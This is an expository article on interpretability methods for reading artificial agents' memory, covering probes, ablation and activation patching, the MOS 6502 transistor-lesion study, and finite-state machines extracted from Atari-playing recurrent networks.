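# Reading an Artificial Agent's Memory by Inspecting Its Internals: Methods and Limits

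## What an agent stores, and what it means to see it

An artificial agent is a program or machine that takes in observations, acts on its surroundings, and can be affected by earlier events when it acts. Examples include game-playing neural networks, many robots, and assistants built on language models. An earlier event can affect a later action only if it leaves a trace somewhere, and in an artificial agent people can usually get at that trace. They can copy every number in a neural network, stop the network between two steps, change one value and start it again, which nobody can do with a whole living brain.

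Mechanistic interpretability, the research field that tries to explain neural networks from their internal parts, depends on access to those parts. But an observer can have a complete printout of an agent's memory and still not know what the numbers represent, or whether the agent would act differently without them. How far does seeing stored information support claims about how an agent remembers and computes?

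### The agent as a loop

Two equations describe most of what an agent does:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t))

a(t) = g(h(t))

At time step t, the agent receives an observation o(t) and has a state h(t), which is whatever it carries over from earlier steps. The update rule f combines the state and the observation to produce the next state, and the policy g picks the action a(t) from the state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives nearly the same pair of functions, except that his update also takes in the last action. In the simplest design, f appends each new observation to a list, so h(t) is the agent's whole history. Many agents store a compressed version of that history instead, and *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025) treats both designs with the same two functions.

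The equations also show that traces of the past can be in four places: the network's weights, its activations, an external store, and the agent's surroundings. The weights hold traces because training shaped the rules f and g. The state h(t) carries traces from step to step, either in the activations or in an external store such as a file. The input o(t) can bring old information back in if the agent or someone else has left a mark on the surroundings.

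### Four places to keep information

Training sets a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it transforms its inputs. They stay the same from one run to the next until someone retrains or edits the network, so an observer can copy all of them at once. But the weights are hard to interpret because none is labeled with what it represents. In *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory in language models, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) rate memory inside the model as the weakest kind for auditing and deletion. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of agents that also handle images, adds that such memory is hard to trace to the particular observations behind it.

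Activations are the numbers a network computes while it runs on a particular input. Most are gone by the next step. A recurrent network carries some of them forward as its recurrent state, a short-term memory that typically lasts until the episode ends. A language model's key-value cache is similar. It holds intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) so far, and usually lasts for one session. An observer can record all of this exactly, but only while the agent runs or by running it again on the same input. Size is also a problem. *KEEP* (2026), which describes a planning system that saves key-value caches as its memory, notes that they grow in proportion to the number of tokens and can quickly outgrow the graphics processor's memory.

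An external store is a memory separate from the network, such as a table of slots, a database or a text file, which the network writes to and reads from. Its contents last until something overwrites or deletes them, often across many sessions, and anyone can read a store that holds plain text. In language-model agents, the harness manages this store. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for the ordinary code that wraps around the model, builds its prompts and maintains its state.

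Even when an agent's whole memory store is readable, the model receives only the part that is retrieved. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) writes retrieval as m(t) = R(M(t), o(t), Q), where M(t) is the whole store, o(t) is the agent's current observation, Q is the task, and R is the operation that selects the relevant part, m(t). Someone who reads the whole store therefore sees more than the model did, and also needs a log of what each retrieval returned.

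An agent's surroundings can also serve as memory. A reader who folds down the corner of a page doesn't need to remember the page number. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made a different observation earlier. In this example, a reader who finds the corner folded must have seen it unfolded before. The paper proves that a history containing an artifact can drop at least one entry and still carry the same information about what comes next.

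In one set of experiments, simple learning agents searched a 13-by-13 grid for a goal, with or without a visible path on the floor. An agent with 16 weights per action and the shortest path in view earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. The path counts as memory only in a loose sense, because the experimenters drew it and it recorded nothing the agent had done. In a closer case, the agent's own movements left a fading trail. The trail also helped, but the statistical test gave a clear result at only one agent size, 256 weights per action. Such a mark lasts until something in the environment changes it. It is easy to log, but an observer who inspects only the network will miss it.

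### Four claims about stored information

Once there is a record of the storage, an observer can make four claims about it, each harder to establish than the last:

1. The storage is visible: the observer can record its values.
2. The content is decodable: from those values the observer can recover some fact about the past.
3. The content is used: changing it changes the agent's behaviour in the way the content predicts.
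4. The computation is explained: the observer can state, step by step, how the agent writes, keeps and reads the information, and the account holds up in new tests.

Visibility requires only a complete record, and the usual mistake is to leave something out, such as the trail on the floor. The other claims require experiments, and a hypothetical agent with two memory cells is enough to show how one of them can be true while another is false.

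An agent sees a light, o(0), that is red or green with equal chance and then goes out. Two steps later, its action a(2) must be a left turn if the light was red and a right turn if it was green. Both of its memory cells store the colour in h(1) and h(2), as +1 for red and −1 for green. Only one cell is connected to the action, and the other doesn't affect anything else in the agent. The rule g turns the agent left when the connected cell is above zero, and right otherwise.

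### Reading the cells

How much does a cell reveal about the light? Mutual information puts a number on this. It measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over every pair of values x and y. The term p(x,y) is the probability that they occur together, while p(x) and p(y) are their separate probabilities. If the variables are independent, p(x,y) equals p(x) times p(y), so the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the mutual information is zero. For the light and either cell, two pairs occur, red with +1 and green with −1, each half the time. Each pair contributes ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼), which is half a bit. Both cells therefore carry one bit about the light, which is all the information in a choice between two equally likely colours.

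In a network with thousands of activations, nobody can work out that sum directly, so researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts some fact from the activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes training a probe as a way of estimating mutual information. Here the probe is trivial. It answers "red" if the value is positive, and it is correct every time, on either cell.

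Scores from real networks are harder to interpret. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8, which cannot be called high or low without a comparison. Probes recover a good deal even from networks with random weights, and a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang, whose 2019 work Belinkov discusses, therefore train the same probe again on shuffled labels, which it can learn only by memorising, and subtract that score from the real one.

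A probe can also fail when the information is there. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, give the example of a store that keeps only the square of a number drawn from a bell curve around zero. The square reveals the number's size, so the mutual information is above zero. But the sign is lost, so no reader can get a lower average squared error than by guessing zero every time. In other cases, there is too little data. When Su and Zhang looked in an image network for a drone's radial velocity (how fast the distance to it changes), the best of their combined readouts reached a correlation of 0.08. But with their sample, the test could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or more, so the null result is very weak evidence that the information was absent.

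A probe can do better than the agent's own answers even when no information went missing inside the network. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example in which a model always answers "class zero", although one of its output scores tracks the correct answer perfectly. A probe of the preceding state is correct on every trial the model gets wrong, but the scores contain everything the probe found. The information is lost only when the model turns its scores into a single answer.

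### Changing the cells

Finding out whether an agent uses the information a probe can read requires intervening on the agent's internals. One way is ablation, which means removing or zeroing a component to see what behaviour depends on it. The agent still makes the correct turn every time when the unconnected cell is zeroed. Zeroing the connected cell means that g always receives 0, so the agent goes right whatever the colour was. This is correct on green trials and wrong on red ones, so accuracy falls to chance, 50 per cent.

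Patching replaces activations from one run with those from another. For example, an experimenter can save the connected cell's value on a red trial, then write it into that cell just before the turn on a green trial. The agent goes left, as if the light had been red. Patching the unconnected cell in the same way has no effect.

| | Connected cell | Unconnected cell |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the colour | 1 bit | 1 bit |
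| Probe accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Correct turns after zeroing the cell | 50% | 100% |
| Turn on a green trial with the red value patched in | left (wrong) | right (correct) |

Patching is still useful after ablation has picked out the connected cell, because ablation can also pick out a cell that holds no information about the light. Suppose the agent had another cell that always held +1, and that g multiplied the colour by it before choosing a turn. Zeroing this constant cell would also cut accuracy to 50 per cent, but swapping its value between red and green trials would change nothing, because the value is the same in both. Patching between two trials that differ only in colour can therefore show that behaviour depends on the colour a component carries, whereas ablation shows only that it depends on the component.

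The two-cell agent is a toy example, but the separation it shows between what a probe can read and what affects the output is general. Su and Zhang prove this with a representation made of two independent parts, M and Z, and an output that depends only on the sign of Z. A probe can read M perfectly, but changing M never changes the output.

Researchers patch language models in the same way. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the standard experiment, which has three runs. The model first completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third run, it gets the Colosseum sentence again, but researchers replace the activation at one layer and one word position with the corresponding activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda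 (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the choice of sentences determines what the experiment can find. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would show where the model stores the language of the prompt, not where it stores the landmark.

Trained networks can contain information that probes can read but that has little or no effect on their output. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and abstract visual puzzles. Simple probes could read many facts about the task from the internal states, but removing the directions the probes had found hurt performance about as little as removing random directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the last layer, probes read the count well from the parts of the representation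 that correspond to objects, but patching those parts had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

The middle-layer patch proves that those activations affect behaviour, but not that the agent uses their content. Until someone can say what the activations hold, nobody can check that behaviour changed in the way the content predicts. The result therefore doesn't establish use without decodability, which would be awkward for any ranking of claims.

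Interference has blind spots of its own, and redundancy is probably the worst. Rewire the toy agent so that g adds the two cells together and turns left when the sum is above zero. Now both cells feed the action. Yet zeroing either one alone leaves every turn correct, because the other still has the right sign, and only zeroing both brings accuracy down to 50 per cent. An observer who deleted one cell at a time would conclude that neither mattered. (Patching does better here. On a red trial, a green value in one cell cancels the other, the sum is zero, and the agent wrongly goes right.)

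Heimersheim and Nanda report that language models contain backup components that become active when researchers disable the main one. In one study they cite, the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so the main component looked far less important than it was. Deleting a single component can also mislead when information is split between components, or when several features share the same neurons. Results also depend on the details of the method. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied how they corrupted the input and scored the output, and got different results about which parts of the same model were important.

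### What an explanation adds

In the toy agent, both cells copy the light and hold it, and one of them sets the turn. That is the whole explanation, but researchers studying a trained network don't start with one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes several steps between showing that a component matters and explaining a mechanism. Researchers have to say what operation the component performs, predict from that where and when an intervention should have an effect and what it should leave unchanged, and then work out how the components depend on one another.

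A case from neuroscience shows why these steps are separate. When researchers briefly silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, the birds' singing breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream, so its effect was not a reliable way to tell what the region itself does.

The other case Hu and colleagues describe concerns memory over a short delay. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in both halves of its motor cortex show activity that predicts which movement is coming. Each half might hold the plan by itself, both might hold copies, or each might depend on the other. Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities by recording, since the activity appears on both sides in every case. When they briefly silenced one half, its activity pattern soon returned, but when they silenced both,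 it did not return before the delay ended. The result fits two partly redundant stores, each able to restore the other.

That still describes how the stores relate and explains little about the calculation inside either of them. It is also hard to know when an explanation is finished, because it can pass every test so far and still be wrong about an untried case. The strictest check is ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of how the system works. We have this for the toy agent, because whoever invented it also wrote down f and g, but not for brains or trained networks.

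## A game console's processor with every transistor visible

A computer chip is a good place to test methods of inspection, because engineers designed every part of it and know what each part is for. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) analysed the MOS 6502 as if it were a brain. This processor was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. They already knew how the chip worked, and wanted to find out whether they could have learned this using the usual methods of neuroscience.

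The idea came from a half-joking question that the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked in 2002, which was whether a biologist could fix a radio. An engineer would trace the components and draw a circuit diagram. In Brown's (2014) retelling, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, the biologist removes a transistor from each of a hundred radios and records the strange noises they make. Enough of these experiments might produce a neat diagram of boxes and arrows, but nobody could build a radio from it. Jonas and Kording wanted to try this on a system that was more complicated than a radio but still completely understood.

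### Copying the chip

A team called Visual6502 had already made the wiring diagram. They stripped the casing off several chips with hot sulphuric acid and photographed the silicon through microscopes, in 72 tiles totalling 342 million pixels. Software and people then marked the metal and silicon regions and worked out which transistor connects to which. They listed 3,510 transistors this way. The team inferred another 1,018 from the rest of the circuit because they weren't visible in the photographs. These hold a wire's voltage high unless something pulls it down.

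A simulator built from this list calculates the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, accurately enough to run real games. Jonas and Kording ran ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and the simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play and had no working controller, so the recordings show the games starting up without a player.

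### How the processor stores and computes

The 6502 repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, which changes either a value inside the processor or something outside it. The processor keeps values in registers that hold one byte (eight bits) each, including the accumulator, which takes the results of arithmetic, and three others called X, Y and S. The arithmetic logic unit adds and subtracts. The registers hold only a few bytes in total, so a game keeps most of its data in RAM, a separate memory.

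Suppose a player loses a life. One instruction copies the number of lives from RAM into the accumulator, the next subtracts one, and a third writes the result back to RAM. For those few steps the accumulator holds the number of lives, and a moment later it may hold the position of a barrel.

Registers can hold a bit because they contain clocked transistors, which open and close with the chip's clock. When one opens, a new value can enter, and when it closes, the circuit behind it keeps the value it has. The adder needs no memory. It consists of one-bit adders, which each add two bits and a carry to produce a sum bit and a new carry. Each one-bit adder consists of logic gates, such as the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. Each gate consists of a few transistors.

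The same circuits run all three games, and only the program and data in memory differ, so none of these parts is dedicated to lives or barrels. Electrical engineering students learn this hierarchy, from transistors up to registers and instructions. Jonas and Kording judged each analysis by how close it came to that hierarchy.

### Finding the storage from the wiring

The first analysis used only the wiring, and it probably came closest to finding the chip's memory. An algorithm sorted the transistors in the region around the X, Y and S registers into types according to what they connect to and how far away it is. One type contained the clocked transistors that hold the stored bits. Two others were mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another type controlled whether these registers read from or wrote to the data bus, a shared set of wires.

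The wiring alone can reveal where a processor keeps its short-term memory, but the algorithm doesn't label the groups it produces. The researchers recognised one group as storage because they knew the design. The grouping doesn't show that eight of these bits make up a number, or when an instruction would use that number. The "types" are also only differences in wiring, since the transistors are physically all of one kind.

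### Removing one transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording then disabled each of the 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game could still draw its first frame. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference, and for 1,560 none of the games started. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (These numbers add up to 3,511, so at least one of them is slightly off.)

The paper jokes that the chip might have a Donkey Kong transistor, then calls the finding "grossly misleading". Suppose a transistor in the adder helps carry a 1 from the fourth bit to the fifth. The experimenters disabled each transistor by forcing it permanently on, so the damage can show only when a program needs it off. If Donkey Kong needs it off for a sum during start-up and the other two games don't, it will be necessary for Donkey Kong alone among the games tested, even though its job is just to carry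 a 1. A fourth game might need it too, and so might Pitfall a minute after start-up.

The 1,565 harmless removals are just as hard to interpret. Some of those transistors may do work that no game needs before its first frame, and others may have been on whenever it mattered. Like zeroing the constant cell in the toy agent, removing a transistor tests whether behaviour depends on it but does not show what it contributes.

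### Recording the activity

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which plots how often it fires against some feature of what an animal sees or does. For the chip, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike" and plotted the spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned, and the paper shows five of them. The chip's design is known, and none of the five has a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. Their tuning probably arose because both their activity and the picture differed between stages of the game. An observer could still have used them to guess the brightness, which makes it decodable.

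Correlations had a similar problem. Among 64 transistors in the chip as it ran Space Invaders, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet the number switching at the same moment was very different from what independent switching would produce. Recordings from real neurons show the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong group effects, and neuroscientists often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. In the chip, this combination comes from simple switches running a program, and it contains little information about which program is running or why.

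Averaging the activity over whole regions of the chip even produced rhythms like those in brain recordings, though they were by-products of the computation. *Testing our tools* (2016), a blog post about an early version of the study, argues that if an ordinary digital computer produces brain-like data, such data can't be a reason to believe that brains are not digital computers.

The regional averages also went into an attempt to work out which part of the chip influences which. Granger causality, the method used here, compares two predictions of a signal Y, one from its own past and one that adds the past of another signal X:

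Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + a₂₀Y(t−20) + error

Y(t) = b₁Y(t−1) + … + b₂₀Y(t−20) + c₁X(t−1) + … + c₂₀X(t−20) + error

If the second prediction has smaller errors, X is said to "Granger-cause" Y. (The version for the chip also takes the other recorded regions into account.) Because the test measures only prediction, X can pass it without affecting Y if something unrecorded affects X first and Y later.

The method correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator and that the decoder, which interprets instructions, affects the status bits. But it also falsely detected communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, one of the main routes by which the processor moves stored values around. Without the engineers' diagram, no one could have told the correct results from the wrong ones.

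The last analysis approximated the activity of all 3,510 transistors as a mixture of six patterns, which the researchers compared with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns followed the two phases of the clock, and one followed the signal that switches the processor between reading from memory and writing to it. That third pattern shows when the processor reads and writes, but it doesn't identify the bytes involved or what the program does with them. The researchers also chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they could look for matches among 150 pattern-signal pairs. With an unknown system, they would have had no list of known signals to compare the patterns with.

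### Would better experiments have worked?

Some neuroscientists thought the exercise was unfair. According to the 2016 Science News article *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some of the audience at an early presentation accused Jonas of attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading", since brains rewire themselves as they learn and have spare circuits that take over when others fail. I think the stronger objection is to the experiments, because booting a video game uses so many of the chip's functions at once.

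Jonas and Kording write that if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation, removing transistors could have picked out the circuits for that operation. They add that anyone who already suspected that processors contain adders could have looked for one. They conclude that neuroscientists would not understand the chip with their current approaches, but they don't claim that it is impossible to understand.

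A better approach, proposed by Benster in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, is to set the inputs of a single transistor and read its output, do the same for gates and larger modules, and then combine the results with the wiring diagram. This is practical for an adder. Its two input bytes and carry bit total 17 bits, which have 131,072 possible combinations. A simulator that tested one combination per cycle at 1,000 cycles a second would finish in just over two minutes.

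Memory makes a circuit much harder to test, because the output also depends on what the circuit already holds. The accumulator and the X, Y and S registers have more than four billion possible combined states, and at the same speed, testing a single instruction on all of them would take about 50 days. An experimenter has to break the chip into modules first, and the engineers' diagram shows their boundaries. Benster concedes that nobody knows whether the brain has modules of this kind.

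Removing several components together addresses a different weakness, which is that removing them one at a time can miss something important. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, examined this problem in a small network that plays Space Invaders and scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random play. When they silenced one neuron, neuron 0, the score hardly changed. But leaving the neuron in place and cutting only its connection back to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Such a loop is about the simplest way for a network to carry a value from one step to the next, so silencing neurons one at a time had missed a connection that may well matter for memory.

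They then calculated Shapley values, a measure from game theory of how much each member adds to a group:

φ(i) = average of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here v is the score, S is the set of elements already working when element i joins, and the average is taken over the orders in which the elements could join. The toy agent with two redundant cells shows the advantage over single removals, which give both cells a value of zero. In the Shapley calculation, whichever cell joins first raises accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent and the second adds nothing, so each cell gets an average of 25 points. In the Space Invaders network, this method ranked neuron 0 as the most important.

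Shapley values share out credit more fairly, but they still only rank the transistors, so a high value for the carrying transistor would not show that its function is to carry.

### What a chip can show about trained networks

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that people who study the insides of neural networks face many of the same problems as neuroscientists, and both remove parts, record activity and summarize it in simpler form. The chip is therefore a useful warning for people studying neural networks, because the researchers who analyzed it had complete, noiseless data and still fell well short of explaining it.

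The comparison with a trained network fails for the Donkey Kong transistors. A processor is built to run any program, so a transistor was never likely to belong to one game. In a trained network, training for a task shapes the weights themselves, so a component really could be specific to that task. But nobody laid the network out in modules, and it may store a single item across many components. A method that works on the chip could easily fail on a network.

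Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, thinks trained networks are better than a processor for testing neuroscience's methods, partly because their units work more like neurons and partly because nobody knows the answer beforehand. Researchers who know the answer may use it to interpret their results, which can make a method look better than it is. The clustering of the processor's wiring is an example. When there is no known answer, Lindsay would judge a method by whether the explanation it suggests correctly predicts the results of new experiments.

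But it is hard to know whether a test of explanations is any good without trying it on cases where the answer is known, and for this, well-understood systems are still useful. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, assembled ten systems with agreed explanations. They also made broken versions of each explanation, and checked whether more than thirty measures could tell the good from the bad. (Others get known answers from trained networks by planting a secret in a language model.)

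The measures that worked compare the effects of matching interventions on the explanation and on the system itself. Suppose the explanation of a chip is that eight particular bits form a number and that a certain instruction adds one to it. The experimenter sets the number to 5 in the explanation and the bits to 00000101 in the chip, then runs the instruction in both. The explanation gives 6, so the bits in the chip should now be 00000110. The experimenter also has to change parts that the explanation leaves out, to check that they make no difference.

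Only causal measures of this sort reliably separated valid explanations from invalid ones, and only when they included the check on omitted parts. Measures based on matching outputs or on what a probe can decode did not reliably separate them. But Méloux and colleagues used systems they already understood, so they could write the links between the low-level parts and the explanation by hand. A researcher studying a trained network has to find those links first.

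## Atari-playing networks rewritten as finite-state machines

Researchers can look for those links by replacing a network's memory with a finite-state machine small enough to write out by hand. Such a machine has a fixed list of states, like a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked. Each input moves it to another state according to a table, and its current state is its only record of the past. If researchers can turn a trained network into such a machine without changing how it behaves, the states should show what the network remembers.

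*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes work from the 1990s in which researchers grouped the internal states of recurrent networks and treated each group as one state of a finite-state machine. Those networks processed strings of symbols. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) extended the idea to networks that choose actions, including six that play Atari games. The memory of these networks is a list of continuous numbers that changes at every step, whereas evolved circuits that behave like state machines have discrete states to begin with.

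### From continuous numbers to a table

Koul and colleagues wanted a Moore machine, a finite-state machine with one action attached to each state. Each observation moves the machine to a new state, and the machine then takes that state's action. The update rule f from the agent loop becomes a table, and the policy g becomes a list of labels.

They began by letting a trained network play and recording two things at each step: its recurrent state and the features it had computed from the screen. They then trained an autoencoder on each set of recordings. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder E that compresses its input and a decoder D that tries to rebuild the input from the compressed version. In this case every unit in the compressed version, known as the bottleneck, had to be −1, 0 or +1:

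b(x) = D(quantize(E(x)))

The usual activation function, tanh, is steep around zero, so units rarely settle there. Koul and colleagues replaced it with a function that has a slope of zero at x = 0 and still levels off at −1 and +1:

φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

Rounding also blocks the error signal that trains a network, because a small change in the input usually leaves the rounded value the same. They used the standard remedy, which is to ignore the rounding step when passing errors backwards.

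Next, they inserted the two autoencoders into the network, so that everything it carried from one step to the next and everything it took from the screen had to pass through three-valued units. Where reconstruction errors lowered the score, the researchers trained the modified network further, until its action probabilities were close to the original's.

The modified network then played again while the researchers listed every distinct pattern in the bottlenecks. Each memory pattern became a state and each screen pattern became an observation. A table recorded which state followed each pair of state and observation that occurred. A standard algorithm then minimised the machine by merging states it could treat as equivalent, and the researchers merged observations that had identical effects.

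Koul and colleagues tried training networks with three-valued memory from the start, but never got one to play Atari games well.

### Tests with known answers

The researchers first tried the method on three small tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. The environment in each task has four hidden modes, and the agent must pick the action that matches the current one. At each step the agent sees a number between 0 and 1. On some steps the number reveals the mode by falling in the quarter of the range assigned to it, and on others the number is random.

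In Amnesia, the mode changes at random on every step and the number always reveals it, so the agent needs no memory. In Blind, the number is always random, but the modes follow a fixed schedule, so the agent has to count steps. In Tracker, the number reveals each new mode only on its first step, so the agent must read the mode from the number, remember it, and count how long it lasts.

The method produced the correct machine almost every time. For Amnesia, the machine had four states and four observations, and each observation determined the next state regardless of the current one. For Blind, it had ten states and a single observation, so the input could not affect the action. For Tracker, it had ten states and four observations with three of the four combinations of bottleneck sizes. With the smallest combination, it had 50 states and scored 98 per cent.

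Koul and colleagues also used seven standard grammars, each defining a set of strings of 0s and 1s that the network should accept. One allows only strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, which takes four states to check. With a bottleneck of 16 units, the method found 316 states and minimised them to four. With eight units, it could get no lower than 115 states, and the resulting machine made mistakes on 4 per cent of the strings. The original network was the same in both cases and made no mistakes.

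All of these tests compare the machine with the best solution to the task, which isn't quite the same as the way the network solved it. The Amnesia machines had six or seven states before minimisation, and one of the Tracker machines had 91. The extra states may represent distinctions that the network made but the task didn't require.

### Pong in three states

The Atari networks had a recurrent layer of 32 units and took the screen as an 80-by-80 grey image. A memory bottleneck of 64 three-valued units has about 3.4 × 10³⁰ possible patterns, but a network playing Pong used only a few hundred of them. With one combination of bottleneck sizes, the Pong machine had 373 states and 372 observations. Minimising it reduced these to 3 states and 10 observations, and the machine still scored the maximum of 21.

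The Pong machine had one state for each of the three actions, and each observation led to the same state regardless of the state before, as in Amnesia. Koul and colleagues concluded that the Pong policy needed no memory. They drew the opposite conclusion for Bowling, where the machine had only one observation, so its actions followed a fixed opening series and then a loop. Researchers call such a policy open-loop because what the agent sees does not affect what it does. The Freeway machine moved up at every step. The machines for Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing depended on both memory and the screen.

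In Pong, Freeway, Bowling and Boxing, the modified networks scored as well as the originals, or nearly as well. But in Breakout, the original network scored 773 and the best modified version scored 423. After clearing the first board, a player has to press the fire button to continue, and the modified network never pressed it. This moment is rare in the recordings, so the autoencoders reproduced it badly.

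The Breakout result shows that inserting a bottleneck is an intervention on the network's memory. The bottleneck removes whatever the three-valued code cannot hold, and the score then shows whether losing that information matters. When the score doesn't drop, as in Bowling, where no further training was necessary, that is good evidence that the finer detail didn't matter for that score. However, the researchers hadn't worked out what the states or observations meant in any of the Atari games, even for the smallest machines.

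### Starting from the larger machines

Koul and Fern returned to the problem with new colleagues and found that the minimised machines were hard to learn from. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021) reports that minimisation merges states without regard to what is happening in the game, so frames from unrelated moments of play that look quite different to a person can all lead to the same state. The researchers therefore kept the large machines and made them easier to read in other ways.

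Most of the reductions only tidy the diagram. The researchers replaced each long, unbranched series of states with a single arrow labelled with the length of the series. They treated a loop that the machine goes round only once as part of the series, and merged parallel arrows between the same two states. They also collapsed the periods at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect. The remaining states are the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

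To find out what a decision point responds to, Danesh and colleagues took two frames that led down different branches and calculated how much each pixel contributed to the difference between them. The results were often strange. In Pong, the network won each point with nearly the same "kill shot", and one of its machines had a decision point that branched into several versions of that shot. The frames that led to different versions were almost identical. The branch depended on the ball's starting position, which differs slightly between odd and even rounds.

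The researchers tested whether each choice mattered using what they call functional pruning. At each decision point, they removed the least-used branch, sent the machine down the most-used one instead, and let it play. If the score stayed within a set tolerance, they removed the branch for good and tried the next. Unlike the other reductions, functional pruning can change what the machine does.

Danesh and colleagues applied their approach to seven Atari games and three control tasks. The control tasks include CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart, and Lunar Lander, in which it lands a spacecraft. The table gives some of their results, with an arrow from the value before pruning to the value after it. The last column shows the result of minimising the same machine instead of pruning it.

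| | Decision points | States | Score | Decision points if minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, smaller bottlenecks | 0 → 0 | 383 → 383 | 21 → 21 | 3 |
| Pong, larger bottlenecks | 2 → 0 | 384 → 271 | 21 → 21 | 4 |
| Space Invaders | 102 → 0 | 1,700 → 1,314 | 1,820 → 1,820 | 30 |
| CartPole | 6 → 2 | 7 → 4 | 500 → 500 | 2 |
| Lunar Lander | 195 → 184 | 1,426 → 1,387 | 180.4 → 172.2 | 41 |

Removing every decision point in this way did not lower any Atari machine's score, and it raised the Ms. Pac-Man score by 20 points. Each machine was left with a fixed sequence of actions that did not depend on the screen. The same happened with networks that the researchers trained with R2D2, a newer algorithm, and those networks scored far higher in several of the games.

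The machines for the control tasks kept decision points that made sense. The pruned CartPole machine mostly alternated between a state that pushes left and a state that pushes right, and it switched from left to right when the pole's velocity passed a threshold. In Lunar Lander, distance to the ground was usually the most important input, and pruning removed few branches.

### Two machines for one loop

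In the first row for Pong, the large machine has no decision points, so its actions seem not to depend on the screen. Minimising it produces a machine with three states, and in each state the observation affects which state comes next. Koul and colleagues had interpreted a three-state Pong machine as a policy that needs the screen but no memory. The same recordings therefore seem to support two opposite descriptions of what the network remembers.

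A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a game shows three screens, A, B and C, in that order and then starts again, whatever the player does. An agent moves up at A, moves down at B and stays still at C. An observer names three states after these actions and records which state follows each combination of state and screen:

| State before | Screen A | Screen B | Screen C |
|---|---|---|---|
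| Up | – | Down | – |
| Down | – | – | Stay |
| Stay | Up | – | – |

Only three of the nine cells have an entry, because the other combinations never occur. To get a complete machine, the observer has to fill in the other six. Copying each entry down its column gives a machine in which screen A always leads to Up, screen B to Down and screen C to Stay, so the action depends only on the screen. Copying each entry along its row gives a machine in which Up always leads to Down, Down to Stay and Stay to Up, so the action depends only on the time step.

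Both machines match any recording of this game, however long. The screen and the time step each carry all log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information about the action, because each determines the other. There are 729 ways to fill the six blanks with these three states, and all of them fit the recordings.

An altered run could show whether the agent's action depends on the screen or on the time step. If the experimenter shows screen A twice in a row, the agent will be in state Up when it sees the second A. It will move up again if its action depends on the screen, and down if it depends on the time step. The experimenter has to run this test on the original network, because the extracted machine's transition table has only a blank or a guess in the cell for state Up and screen A. One run settles only that cell, since a network might rely on the screen in some situations and on its memory in others.

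Koul and colleagues used a minimisation algorithm designed for tables with blanks, so it can merge states that never conflict in the recordings. This probably explains the Pong result. The table for the 383-state machine has 141,327 cells, most of them presumably blank, and the small machine is one way of filling them in. Lunar Lander offers some support for this explanation. Its situation varies from one episode to the next, so a machine is more likely to reach combinations missing from the recordings, and minimisation reduced the score from 204.9 to 147 in one case.

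The large Pong machine may also be wrong. If the bottleneck makes such fine distinctions that every moment of a repeatable game gets its own state, then each state has only one successor and no decision point can appear. Even a network that responded to the screen at every step would then produce the same diagram. The Boxing machine, with 1,274 states and no decision points, has the same problem.

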